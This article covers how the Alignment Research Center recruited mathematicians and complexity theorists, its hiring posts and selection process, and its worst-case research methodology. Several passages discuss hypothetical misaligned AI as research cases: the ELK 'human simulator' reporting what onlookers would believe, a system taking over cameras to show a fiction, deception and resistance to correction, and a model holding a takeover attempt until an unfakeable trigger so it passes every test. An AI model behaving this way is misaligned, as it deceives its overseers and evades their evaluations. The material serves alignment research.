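# How the Alignment Research Center pitched alignment theory to complexity theorists and mathematicians

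## The Alignment Research Center and the theorists it wanted to recruit

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does theoretical research on making AI systems do what people intend. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had led alignment research at OpenAI, founded it in 2021. ARC has since tried to recruit people trained in theoretical computer science, mathematics or physics, many of them new to AI safety, by presenting the subject as a source of precise problems.

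### Alignment, guarantees and a tampered camera

Alignment means making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend. A capable system that pursues something its developers did not want is clearly misaligned, whereas a chatbot that gets a sum wrong may simply lack the skill. The Alignment Research Center calls its goal "intent alignment" and describes it as training models to be helpful and honest, where powerful models might otherwise try to manipulate and deceive people. Developers build these systems with a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs score well, rather than by writing rules for the behaviour. This makes alignment difficult because quite different internal computations can get the same score, then produce different outputs in situations that training never covered.

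Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of computation. Its branches include complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or data a problem requires, and learning theory, which studies what can be proved about programs that improve with data. Theorists mostly prove theorems about algorithms, and much of a theorem's significance depends on which inputs it covers.

Quicksort, a common method for sorting a list, shows why. In its simplest version, the program takes the first item as a "pivot", compares every other item with it, puts the smaller ones on one side and the larger ones on the other, and repeats the procedure on each side. If the list is 1,000 different numbers in random order, the pivot usually falls somewhere in the middle, so the pieces shrink quickly and the program makes about 11,000 comparisons on average. If the list is already in order, the pivot is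 always the smallest item, so each round removes only one number and the program makes 999 + 998 + … + 1 = 499,500 comparisons.

An average-case guarantee is a claim that a method works well on typical cases drawn from a stated random distribution. Quicksort with this pivot rule has a good one. A worst-case guarantee is a claim that a method works for every case in a class, including one chosen by an adversary. In its worst case, the same program is about 45 times slower. Merge sort, which halves the list, sorts each half and merges the results, never needs more than 8,977 comparisons for 1,000 items. Quicksort's bad case can arise without an adversary because people often give sorting programs lists that are already in order, so "random order" was a poor description of real inputs. Worst-case guarantees are harder to get, however, and for many problems with easy typical inputs, nobody knows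 a method that is fast on every input.

A recurring alignment problem is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means training a model to report what it internally represents as true, even where humans cannot check. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set it out in a 2021 report, which Christiano lists in *Publications* under the subtitle "how to tell if your eyes deceive you". For example, an AI system might guard a diamond in a vault and predict what the vault's camera will show. A burglar takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the screen still shows a diamond. To predict that picture correctly, the system may have had to represent the tampering, and so the theft, internally. Its owners, who see only the screen, want to ask whether the diamond is still there and get an answer that draws on that representation. Rewarding answers that people judge correct does not ensure this,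 because the system could instead report what a person watching the screen would believe. Wherever people can check, that answer matches what is really in the vault and earns the same reward. The two answers differ when someone has tampered with the camera, and then the people training the system cannot supply the right one.

### From learning theory to a nonprofit

Christiano made his name in theoretical computer science before he worked on AI. His 2011 paper with four co-authors on approximating the maximum flow through a network won a best paper award at STOC, one of the field's main conferences. He wrote about quantum money with Scott Aaronson in 2012, and won best student paper prizes at STOC in 2014 and at COLT, the learning theory conference, in 2016. In the COLT paper, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) offered "a very strong correctness guarantee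 under extremely pessimistic assumptions", which already shows the taste relevant here.

Christiano developed the idea further in his Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Manipulation-resistant online learning* (2017). The complexity theorist Umesh Vazirani chaired his committee. The thesis starts with an online marketplace that trains a program to recommend merchants whom customers will review well. A dishonest merchant pays for good reviews, and the program learns to recommend that merchant, which meets its objective but isn't what the designer intended.

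To deal with this, Christiano supposed that some unknown set of users report honestly, while the rest may lie however they like, with perfect information and full coordination. He then bounded the "regret" of the honest users, which is their total loss minus the loss they would have had if all of them had followed the single best recommendation rule from the start. In the simplest setting, the additional regret per user is roughly √(kα), ignoring constants, where α is the fraction of manipulative users and k is the number of decisions per user. If one user in a hundred is a manipulator and each user makes 10,000 decisions, the bound is about 10 units of loss per user, or a thousandth of a unit per decision. The figure per decision keeps falling as k grows, but the bound offers little protection at the start, when users have made only a few decisions. Christiano got a tighter bound by using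 a map of who knows whom, reasoning that honest people have few dishonest friends. Both results are worst-case guarantees for a learning system in a setting where the objective differs from the intention, and neither requires a statistical model of the users.

His work at OpenAI, from 2017 to 2021, was much more experimental. He was first author of a 2017 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a system's outputs and training pushes the system towards the ones they prefer. He later ran the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021).

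Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021. Three months later, answering readers' questions online in *AMA*, he said he had left largely because he wanted to work on "more conceptual/theoretical issues in alignment" and thought OpenAI was not the best place to do that. He would probably have gone sooner if a colleague's exit had not left him managing the team. One of his lesser reasons for leaving was that many of the people he used to talk with had also left. He still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do applied work.

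*Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) introduced the organisation in the last week of April 2021, when Christiano was its only researcher. He planned to look for an algorithm, or at least ideas for one, that AI companies could adopt straight away and that would leave them better placed for later systems. He gave about 50-50 odds that anyone could develop an algorithm that "really looks on paper like it should just work" for powerful systems, and thought that most people around him considered it unlikely. He expected the first hires to be people who wanted to do his kind of theory.

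### Why theorists

Theorists were the obvious people to ask for help with that plan. The Alignment Research Center says it is unsatisfied with any algorithm if it can see a plausible way the algorithm would eventually fail, so its staff can discard most proposals on paper without building anything. Theorists who spent their doctorates designing algorithms and looking for inputs that defeat them have practised the same routine. Christiano also saw a shortage of such work, complaining in 2021 that people "just don't do much theoretical work on ML [machine learning] alignment". He had co-authors and prizes in the theorists' own field, so he could speak to them as a peer, which very few people in AI safety could do.

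Alignment was a looser fit for theorists than this suggests, because its problems mostly lack exact definitions. Christiano's dissertation, by contrast, defined loss and regret exactly before its first theorem. In 2021 he gave an example that looks like ordinary theory: given a test A, itself a neural network, learn a function f whose output f(x) passes the test for every input x. The task is supposed to be possible only because the test is in some sense easy to satisfy, and he did not think anyone had an adequate definition of "easy". A researcher had to keep the application in mind "to actually know the rules of the game". A theorist who accepted the invitation would therefore spend much of their time working out what the theorem should be about.

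He liked well-posed problems and proving things about them, but he told a reader who asked about Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic research programme and similar work that he did not expect to apply such algorithms directly to alignment. He hoped to learn something useful from the work, and rated it a little below research he saw as more directly applicable. He advised junior researchers to first gain a reasonably deep understanding of machine learning, and then a broader and shallower background that included algorithms and learning theory.

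### Two teams, and who ran them

Besides its theory team, ARC had a second team, ARC Evals, which tested the most capable AI models from outside the companies that built them. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to leave ARC, and on 4 December 2023 it took the name METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, as it became a separate nonprofit. Its needs also differed from the theory team's. That December it was offering bounties for tasks that would measure how well AI agents work on their own, and the following May it advertised for machine learning engineers. Christiano served on METR's board and advised it, though METR's *Paul Christiano* now states that he has no affiliation with it. The theory team kept the ARC name, and it was the team that appealed to complexity theorists and mathematicians.

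Christiano's next job was closer to METR's work than to ARC's. On 16 April 2024, the US government named him head of AI safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). He was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that bear on national security. Elizabeth Kelly was the institute's director at the time, though interviewers sometimes introduce Christiano as its head. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he stayed on as technical lead.

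Jacob Hilton led ARC while Christiano was in government. Like Christiano, he had come from OpenAI, and he holds a doctorate in set theory. In December 2025, his profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, still listed him as executive director.

Christiano returned as executive director in the summer of 2026, and his website listed him in the role by 22 July. He announced the move in *Returning to ARC* (2026), writing that Hilton would stay as vice-president of research and that he himself would keep working for the government one day a week. He argued that existing methods of alignment and control have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and that ARC's approach is the most promising single backup. That approach had changed a good deal since he described it in 2021. ARC now wants to find explanations of how a trained network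 produces its behaviour, use them to predict what the network will do in new situations, and then train against those predictions.

Christiano's first bet is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and he thinks most working mathematicians and physicists already believe some form of this. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls it the "no coincidence principle", meaning that a very surprising mathematical fact has a reason that someone can state. On this view, a large language model differs from the objects they study only in being far more complicated. A number theorist can apply an existing conviction to a new object, which makes this invitation easier to accept than one that begins with AI catastrophe.

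The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, and Christiano gives this less than even odds. He sees about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers redundant. This isn't directly comparable to the 50-50 estimate from 2021, which was about whether anyone could develop such an algorithm at all and had no deadline. The deadline now matters a great deal. When Patel (2026) interviewed him as head of ARC in November for *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow.

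On 9 September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The Foundation said he would join its own board and its Safety and Security Committee, but would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board. As a government adviser, he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

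ARC has stayed small. In 2021 Christiano pictured its staff doubling every year or two if things went well, and said he would be surprised to want to stop below ten people. In September 2026 ARC listed five full-time researchers, including Christiano and Hilton, and one person in operations. The staff is smaller than he pictured partly because the evaluations team left. When ARC announced Christiano's return, it forecast rapid growth and another round of researcher hiring within a few months. It also advertised for an "automation lead", an engineer who would hand as much of ARC's technical work as possible to language models.

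## Hiring posts and the selection process, 2021 to 2026

*ARC is hiring!* (Christiano and Xu, 2021) advertised ARC's first vacancies in December 2021, within eight months of Christiano's announcement. ARC opened another round on 12 June 2023 with *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, and in January 2024 it added a notice to that post saying it had paused hiring. In 2026, prospective applicants could also consult the hiring page on ARC's website, a fellowship listing in MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, and Christiano's *Returning to ARC*.

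| Text | Whom ARC wanted | Work on offer | What to study first |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021, Christiano and Xu | One or two researchers who would enjoy proposing "algorithms and counterexamples" | Theory aimed at alignment strategies that keep working as models grow | The report on eliciting latent knowledge |
| June 2023, Alignment Research Center | People with a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science, with or without alignment experience | "Concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science", and less formal questions | Matrix completion problems, a blog post on the Game of Life, and an appendix to a paper |
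| January 2024 notice, Alignment Research Center | Nobody until the second half of 2024 | As in June 2023 | As in June 2023 |
| Current hiring page, Alignment Research Center | Visiting researchers, all year round, mostly with a strong theoretical background | No description | No suggestion |
| Winter 2026 fellowship, MATS | Fellows with the mathematical level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university | Mostly theory: estimating a network's behaviour from its weights, and finding counterexamples | A blog post on ARC's research direction |
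| *Returning to ARC*, 2026 | Researchers, a chief of staff and an automation lead | Finding explanations of how trained networks behave, and automating that research | No suggestion |

### From a report on honesty to "concrete problems"

In December 2021 ARC's research staff consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu, who hoped to hire one or two people early in 2022. They most wanted applicants who were excited about proposing the kinds of algorithms and counterexamples in ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), published that month. They said the report was probably the best way to understand their work. Applicants could therefore try the work before applying, by thinking of a training method that might make a model answer honestly and then looking for a situation in which it would fail. Christiano and Xu thought people who already had such ideas might be an especially good fit, even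 if the ideas didn't work.

Christiano and Xu also valued experience of designing algorithms, proving theorems or formalising concepts, and broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, from which ARC often drew its test cases. A complexity theorist would have had all of this. But the pair hoped for people who had "thought a lot about the AI alignment problem", especially for very powerful systems, which few complexity theorists can have done by 2021. This was only a preference, and they were open to people from other fields and to people with no research background. Even so, the advertisement probably made most sense to someone who already followed debates about alignment.

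ARC's answers to readers' questions assumed a similar audience. One reader asked how ARC differed from groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older Berkeley nonprofit that also does theoretical alignment work. ARC replied that its own style was "algorithm-first" and MIRI's was "understanding-first". Another reader asked whether ARC assumed that advanced AI would come out of machine learning. Christiano replied under ARC's post that this was plausible and that he thought it useful to reason about something that already exists. He expected the work to have a reasonable chance of helping even if AI took another form.

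By June 2023 Jacob Hilton had become the third permanent member of the theory team, which also had up to three temporary members. ARC now said that its research was running into concrete mathematical problems, and that it was particularly keen to hire people with the relevant training "regardless of whether they have worked on AI alignment before". It also said that it needed theorists more than it had in the previous round. ARC had already been willing to take newcomers in 2021, but it no longer listed having thought about alignment for a long time among the things that would help an applicant.

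The suggested reading changed more, from one long report to samples of ARC's problems. The most formal were matrix completion problems, where the task is to determine whether the gaps in a table of numbers can be filled so that the whole table has a required property. The least formal was a blog post, *Finding gliders in the game of life*, about small patterns that travel across the grid of a simple simulation. A lot of ARC's research fell between the two, and ARC gave the example of repairing "cumulant propagation", a method that carries statistical summaries of the inputs through a calculation one step at a time.

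ARC warned that the matrix problems were "unusually difficult, self-contained and well-posed", which made them more suitable for prizes. Most of ARC's work was less clearly defined. Without the warning, a mathematician could easily have taken the problems as typical of the job, since they were the part that outsiders could most readily understand and pass on to colleagues.

The 2023 post also briefly described ARC's goal, which was to develop "formal heuristic arguments" that a machine could check, like formal proofs. Unlike proofs, which are final, these arguments would be open to revision. In this they would resemble the results of mechanistic interpretability, which analyses a neural network's internal computation to produce explanations of its behaviour that people can follow but may later have to revise.

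ARC had two uses in mind for formal arguments about neural networks. Interpretability researchers lacked exact definitions for some of their central concepts, including "feature", and a formal theory might supply some. An argument that explained why a network did well in training might also help to flag new inputs that caused unusual behaviour inside the network, which ARC calls "mechanistic anomaly detection". The first use would appeal to mathematicians who enjoy turning vague ideas into definitions, even if they have no particular interest in AI.

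The working conditions would also have looked familiar to an academic. Researchers mostly worked on a problem alone and checked in with an adviser about twice a week, and ARC compared much of the work to research in pure mathematics or theoretical computer science. The main difference was that newcomers would help decide what the group should study, which took up a significant part of everyone's time and often came up at the weekly meeting. ARC also shared its office with other alignment groups, including Redwood Research, so new hires with no background in alignment would hear plenty of discussion about it.

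One reader was puzzled that ARC wanted physicists. ARC replied that its kind of mathematical problem-solving seemed to be common in theoretical physics. Gaussian integrals and permanents, for example, had come up in its work and also appear in quantum field theory. (The permanent of a square matrix is computed like the determinant, but without the minus signs.) ARC didn't consider this a strong reason to prefer physicists, and said applicants only needed to be able to pick up topics in probability, complexity theory and discrete mathematics as they went.

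Another commenter offered a different reason for wanting physicists, arguing that physics mattered to alignment itself. On this view, telling an AI system to do something in the physical world, and not just fool its own sensors, is a problem that depends on physical law. This was the commenter's own idea, whereas ARC wanted physicists for their technique.

### From the pause to the texts of 2026

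ARC paused hiring about seven months after opening the 2023 round. It expected to start again in the second half of 2024 and would accept expressions of interest before then, but didn't plan to process them. It gave no reason in the notice. The previous summer it had told applicants that it had no fixed number of posts to fill and could only grow so fast, so the pause doesn't necessarily mean that the applications were weak.

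The current hiring page is much shorter than either of the earlier posts. ARC says that most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background, and again gives mathematics, physics and computer science as examples. Experience running machine learning experiments is a plus, but an applicant can be strong without it. The page describes no research problem and recommends no paper, so applicants must find out for themselves what the research is and why it might help with alignment.

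MATS pairs its fellows with mentors at research organisations, and the mentors for the ARC places include Hilton and Christiano. According to the fellowship listing, fellows need mathematical maturity and a background in mathematics, physics or computer science at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university. They should also be good at explaining technical subjects and willing to engage with ARC's wider agenda. A background in theoretical computer science or the theory of machine learning is an optional extra, so the fellowship can reach people before they specialise.

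Most of the projects are theoretical. A fellow might develop a "mechanistic" algorithm for estimating a network's average output. Such an algorithm works from the weights and, as ARC defines it in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Another fellow might look for counterexamples to a colleague's proposed algorithm, which is close to what Christiano and Xu were offering in 2021. Others might study broader theoretical questions about the limits of whole classes of approaches. Fewer projects involve programming an algorithm to test its performance, or thinking about how ARC's methods could produce an aligned system.

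MATS has published two versions of this listing, which differ on whether fellows must be able to do productive research without formal problem statements. The version without Christiano lists this ability as essential, because ARC's researchers "spend a lot of their time searching for the correct formalization of problems" or work on problems whose exact goal is unclear. The version with Christiano as a mentor lists it as only preferred. That version describes him as executive director, so it dates from his return or later and may be the newer of the two. If so, ARC might by then have had more ready-made problems to give fellows, though it has not given that as the reason for the change.

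Only some of the problems ARC offers theorists are precise, and it has presented those to outsiders. But under either wording, a fellow who can't start until somebody has written down the question is at a disadvantage. Christiano's 2021 remark about knowing "the rules of the game" still applied five years later.

*Returning to ARC* was aimed at people who took the danger of AI seriously but doubted that ARC's theory was the best response. In 2023, ARC had courted mathematicians who might never have thought about alignment. Christiano felt that the AI safety community undervalued ARC's type of work, and he strongly recommended that people who care about AI safety consider a job there. He compared ARC's approach with other alignment research and left the mathematics for later posts. He said ARC was also hiring researchers, but the two jobs he described in detail were automation lead and chief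 of staff. Would-be researchers could register their interest ahead of the next round.

### Interviews, a test and a long visit

The selection process has changed about as much as the advertisements. In the original 2021 post, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) planned a series of interviews of one to two hours each, followed by a paid day-long work sample, and said it would start reviewing applications on 3 January 2022. ARC later revised the post so that applicants would fill in a short form, have one two-hour remote interview and then spend a day at the office in Berkeley. The revised post was also open to interns, whom the original had not mentioned. In both versions, ARC preferred a longer trial but accepted that this wasn't practical for everyone.

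By June 2023, ARC's selection process began with a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, followed by a 30-minute phone call about non-technical matters and a full day of on-site interviews. ARC aimed to make a final decision within six weeks of receiving an application and to pay candidates for their time when it could arrange to.

A take-home test suits an organisation with three permanent researchers that wants applications from strangers. It takes little staff time, and a mathematician who has never heard of ELK can do as well on it as someone who has read everything ARC has published. But it might put good people off. One reader asked whether ARC was looking for "math Olympiad level theorists" or just people who could handle graduate-level work.

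ARC answered that the questions varied but were generally easier than olympiad problems, and that graduates with a relevant background should find them accessible, though the difficulty might change as it refined the process. ARC said it was ultimately interested in research ability rather than in how well people solve self-contained problems under time pressure, so it also considered other signals, such as an applicant's research record. It admitted that "assessing research ability is unfortunately very hard".

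Judging candidates is harder for ARC than for a university department. A department hiring a complexity theorist can read the candidate's papers and ask other complexity theorists about them. ARC could do the same, but the papers would mostly show how well the candidate proves theorems about well-defined questions. A three-hour puzzle test has the same limitation, because every puzzle is precisely stated. Neither the papers nor the test would show much about whether someone can turn a vague worry about a neural network into a question worth answering.

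In 2023 ARC offered visits of one to three months in which people did the job, explicitly to find out whether they would suit a full-time post. It expected to invite around half of the visitors to stay. Applicants could also ask to be hired directly, but ARC expected to agree only for people with a "legible research track-record".

Since then, a visit has become the usual route to a permanent post. The Alignment Research Center offers visiting positions all year round, typically for ten weeks with some flexibility, and most of its team members first came as visitors. It still considers people for permanent posts without a visit, but the requirements are significantly higher. Ten weeks fits roughly into a university summer, so a doctoral student could try the work without leaving their programme. A candidate who must leave another job takes a bigger risk, because the visit is a trial for both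 sides and may not lead to an offer.

The MATS fellowship is an even earlier trial. Fellows work in ARC's Berkeley office, usually on several projects, each chosen in discussion with a mentor. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and often for two or three. A typical fellow also spends about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their research, so several staff members see how they work. Both versions of the listing ask for people who are potentially interested in joining ARC full-time by September 2027, so the fellowship is a way to recruit researchers as well as train them.

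In 2023 one prospective applicant wondered whether to apply immediately or first spend a few months on independent interpretability research. ARC thought applying early probably had a small advantage, because if hiring went better than expected, ARC would need longer before it could absorb more people. If it had no room for a good candidate at the time, it would very likely still want to hire them later, so it advised the applicant to apply whenever they felt comfortable. The pause came less than five months after the end of August, the earliest ARC had said applications might close.

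### A mathematician who was not persuaded

The most substantial criticism of the 2023 post came from Spencer Becker-Kahn, who commented as carboniferous_umbraculum and had the kind of training the post asked for. He had worked in pure mathematics at universities including Cambridge and MIT. According to a profile of him, he had then moved into AI safety, as a senior research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and a scholar at MATS, then called SERI MATS. He therefore already believed that alignment mattered, but he doubted that ARC's mathematics was a good way to work on it.

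Becker-Kahn criticized ARC's paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which he described as "sort of the main advert" for ARC's conceptual work. The paper is about the habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. It poses open problems about how to build a heuristic estimator, a proposed algorithm that would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments pointing out such connections, and return an estimate. Becker-Kahn saw these problems as the paper's main contribution, but it had not convinced him that they were useful or that the answers would be interesting.

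Part of his complaint was that the paper discussed what an estimator could do for neural networks only briefly, in the final appendix, even though its value arguably depended on this. He would have expected the authors to ask, before writing, what they could do with an estimator if they had one. They had also conceded, in the last paragraph, that neither of the uses they had in mind was straightforward.

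Becker-Kahn's other point was that an open problem in mathematics needs some further reason to be worth working on. Famous problems in number theory are open, but so are countless random statements that nobody cares about. The reason might be that a proof seems to require new insight, that the statement might have many consequences, or that stating the problem makes a confused idea rigorous. Becker-Kahn thought ARC should make reasons of this kind explicit. Without them, he could find little answer to the question "Why would I drop whatever else I'm working on" except trust in a vision that ARC had not yet set out.

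He qualified this criticism. He said he had not spent a lot of time trying to understand everything in the paper, and he saw clear advantages in a job at ARC. He also believed there was important work to do that was probably not very different from what ARC had in mind. His comment is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the mathematics but good evidence about the pitch. If a pure mathematician already working on AI safety couldn't see why the problems mattered, a complexity theorist new to the subject would have found it even harder.

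Christiano replied that this was "a reasonable perception and opinion". ARC had written a little about how estimators might help with ELK, but he admitted it was "not particularly clear and doesn't present a complete picture". He said the team had concentrated on finding estimators because he was fairly convinced they would help and considered designing them the main technical risk. Now that ARC was hiring again, he thought it important to explain publicly why estimators would be valuable, and he hoped to write "a reasonable pitch" in the next few weeks.

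He also described a more direct use, which ARC had mentioned in the original document. Suppose a trusted test, C, can detect whether a model's action in a situation x is catastrophic. The developers want a model, M, for which C(x, M(x)) is almost never true once people are using it. Normally they would run the model many times and look for failures, but that works badly when failures are rare. If the model behaves catastrophically on one input in a billion, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of including at least one failure, so training on those trials would almost certainly do nothing to prevent such failures.

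A heuristic estimator would instead give the probability that C(x, M(x)) is true when x comes from any chosen distribution D, even one that nobody can sample efficiently. The developers could search for a D on which the model is particularly likely to fail, estimate the probability of failure there, and adjust the model's weights slightly to reduce it. By repeating this, they could hope to push the failure rate far below one divided by the number of training examples.

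They could also ask how the model would behave on inputs that people can recognise but cannot produce in a laboratory. For example, a correct password is easy to check but hard to guess. Christiano worried that such inputs would be natural triggers for an AI system's attempt to take over, because a system that waited for one would behave well in every test.

He added that anyone who had an estimator could test this application immediately, using a language model to make the first suggestions for D. The application is a good example of what an estimator would be for, and it is easier to follow than the case based on ELK, although Christiano said he had considered it in less detail.

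It addresses Becker-Kahn's point about the open problems less well, because it all depends on having an estimator that works well on large neural networks. A mathematician deciding whether to work on the paper's problems would want to know how likely the answers were to lead to such an estimator, or why they would be interesting if they didn't. Christiano answered the first question mainly with his own conviction and didn't address the second.

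Other readers got more out of ARC's writing. One said the paper had brought energy and optimism to their thinking about why formal verification is a poor fit for AI models. Another recommended ARC's recent blog posts, saying they explained the hope in much more detail than the paper, though they didn't make the route to alignment obvious. A mathematician who started with the paper could miss this fuller explanation. Three years later, in *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gave a short case for ARC's research and again left the longer one to future posts.

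### Hiring someone to automate the research

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) newest vacancies are for people who would help AI take over some of the organization's work. On its hiring page, ARC is "tentatively" accepting expressions of interest from automation engineers, with no concrete timeline for whether or when it would hire any. In *Returning to ARC*, however, Christiano did invite applications for an automation lead, who would be both an engineer and a project manager.

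At the time, ARC's researchers were using a lot of AI assistance, each in their own way. The automation lead would build better tools, make the use of AI more systematic and get access to models and computing power. Christiano wanted someone who would make sure that "we are automating ourselves as quickly as possible". The chief of staff would run ARC's hiring and handle communication, funding and other tasks that would otherwise fall to Christiano.

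Automation could change what ARC needs from theorists. A person can ask a language model to prove a lemma or search for a counterexample to a precisely stated algorithm, and then check the result. Choosing the right formal problem is harder to delegate, because there may be no clear test of whether the choice was good. Christiano warned that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance, which would make human attention even scarcer. If he is right, ARC will have less use for people who are only good at solving well-posed problems, though these are the people its puzzle test and matrix problems were best suited to attract.

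## The claim that alignment can be treated as a worst-case problem

Recruiting theorists made sense for ARC only if some version of alignment resembled the problems they already worked on, and Christiano (2021) argued in *My research methodology* that one did. He most wanted to prevent an AI system from strategically deceiving its developers and resisting their attempts to correct it. He called such a system "egregiously misaligned".

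Most ways of preventing egregious misalignment depend on facts about neural networks, such as what they learn, how they behave in situations unlike their training, and how both change as the networks grow. Researchers can measure these things in current networks, but the results may not hold for later ones. Christiano thought it should be possible to avoid egregious misalignment however the facts turned out, so he wanted a training method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of how it leads to egregious misalignment.

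For Christiano, a story about how an alignment method could fail had to be consistent with what he knew about the world, but it didn't have to be likely. In one of his examples, people watch predicted videos of the future and rate them, and an AI system looks for plans that lead to highly rated videos. It finds a plan that quietly gathers resources, takes over the cameras and shows people a convincing fiction, which scores better than any real future could. Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely eventually, though it might take a long time. He concluded that human feedback, the subject of his 2017 paper, can't handle the worst plausible case.

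### Safe and competitive

A method also has to be competitive. Christiano starts from an "unaligned benchmark", the training procedure developers would use if they ignored alignment, and rejects any alternative that could plausibly turn out either egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which addresses the problem of getting honest answers, requires the modified model to do its original task about as well as the benchmark, run in similar time, and take a similar amount of computation to train.

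Without this condition the problem would be much easier. For example, developers could use only AI systems whose plans people can follow step by step. But if systems with incomprehensible plans turn out to be much more effective, someone will have a strong incentive to build them, and the safe method won't help if nobody uses it.

Christiano admitted that requiring an algorithm to work in the worst case was a much higher bar than requiring it to work in practice, and that it "may just be an impossible task". He thought the work could still be easier in some ways. Thinking of one way for an algorithm to fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice, and researchers can use simple or extreme toy cases because the algorithm has to work in those too. A method that met this bar would also have a good chance of working on future systems that nobody can yet describe. This mattered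 to ARC because a strategy that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another.

Christiano counted many stories as plausible, but he did reject some. In one, an AI system predicts video by simulating the world atom by atom, and people can't connect the atoms to anything they care about. He noticed that this was inconsistent, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and can't simulate itself in full detail. He then found that a system with a less detailed but still alien model would cause the same difficulty, so the objection to the training method stood.

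### The guarded diamond, round by round

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who describes a situation in which it fails. The builder may reply that the situation is implausible and ask for more detail. If it still seems plausible with the detail added, the builder needs a new strategy. In practice the same researcher can play both parts.

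The system guarding the diamond has a predictor, which uses the camera's recent footage and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system searches for action sequences that would get high ratings. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so the builder attaches a "reporter" to the predictor, an extra part that answers questions in ordinary language and can use the predictor's internal calculations.

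The builder first proposes training the reporter only on cases that people can judge confidently. For example, a weak AI system might operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. The builder hopes that a reporter that answers these easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones honestly.

To test this, the breaker supposes that the predictor makes inferences with a Bayes net, a network whose arrows show which quantities depend directly on which others. Given the footage and the actions, the predictor calculates probabilities for everything else in its network. People reason with a Bayes net too, but theirs contains different quantities. The predictor may represent what is at each point in space, whereas a person thinks in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".

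Training could produce two quite different reporters. The "direct translator" finds where the predictor's network represents the diamond, translates the diamond's position into human terms and reports that. The "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from seeing only the actions and the predicted footage. The two score equally well in training unless the people labelling the examples sometimes make mistakes, in which case the simulator scores better because it copies those mistakes.

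The builder's next idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the onlookers, and label the footage. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but an onlooker considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and decides that the camera is fine. In training, a reporter that imitates the onlooker now gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

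The breaker answers with a more thorough simulator that still uses only human concepts but checks for all 100 weaknesses. It catches the operator's trick and misses only tricks that the predictor would also miss, so the training data again can't distinguish it from the translator. It fails later, when a stronger AI system corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows.

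The builder could then use AI assistants to extend human knowledge until it includes the fact about transistors. This might well go wrong if the assistants were misaligned, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that they would be honest. The breaker instead objects that assistants able to explain everything the vault's system had learned might need far more computation than the system itself. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can produce a network that works well without anybody understanding it. A network that predicts how proteins fold may therefore take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. If the assistants were limited to about as much computation as the system, some of its knowledge could remain beyond people, and training could still produce a simulator that uses the best human understanding available.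 The proposal fails because ARC insists on competitiveness.

The builder can also try changing the scoring, for instance by penalising complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning while a translator needs only something like a dictionary. But the breaker can make the predictor's network larger. The simulator stays the same size because it depends only on the human model, but the translator's dictionary may grow until it is more complicated than the simulator.

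Penalising computing time works somewhat better, because the translator might reuse calculations that the predictor has already made. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever set of training examples would give the translator a lasting advantage. None of their proposals solved the problem in the worst case, but some counterexamples were much stronger than others.

ARC continued the game by offering prizes for new ideas. One proposal in ARC's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the explanations a person would find consistent with the footage. Its answers vary without revealing whether the diamond is there.

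### What a complexity theorist would recognise

ARC wants a training strategy A that produces a safe and competitive model in every plausible world w. A theorist would write this as ∃A ∀w P(A, w), where P(A, w) means that A produces such a model in w. A commenter on *My research methodology* compared the procedure to counterexample-guided search in programming languages. A program proposes a candidate, looks for a case that defeats it, adds that case to a list, and then looks for a candidate that handles every case on the list. Each step deals with only one of the two quantifiers, which makes it easier than solving the whole problem at once.

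ARC's adversary, the breaker, has more freedom than the adversary in the sorting example, who can choose only the list given to a fixed algorithm. The builder chooses the training procedure, and the breaker chooses how the trained predictor works inside. If two reporters score equally well, the breaker may also assume that training finds the bad one.

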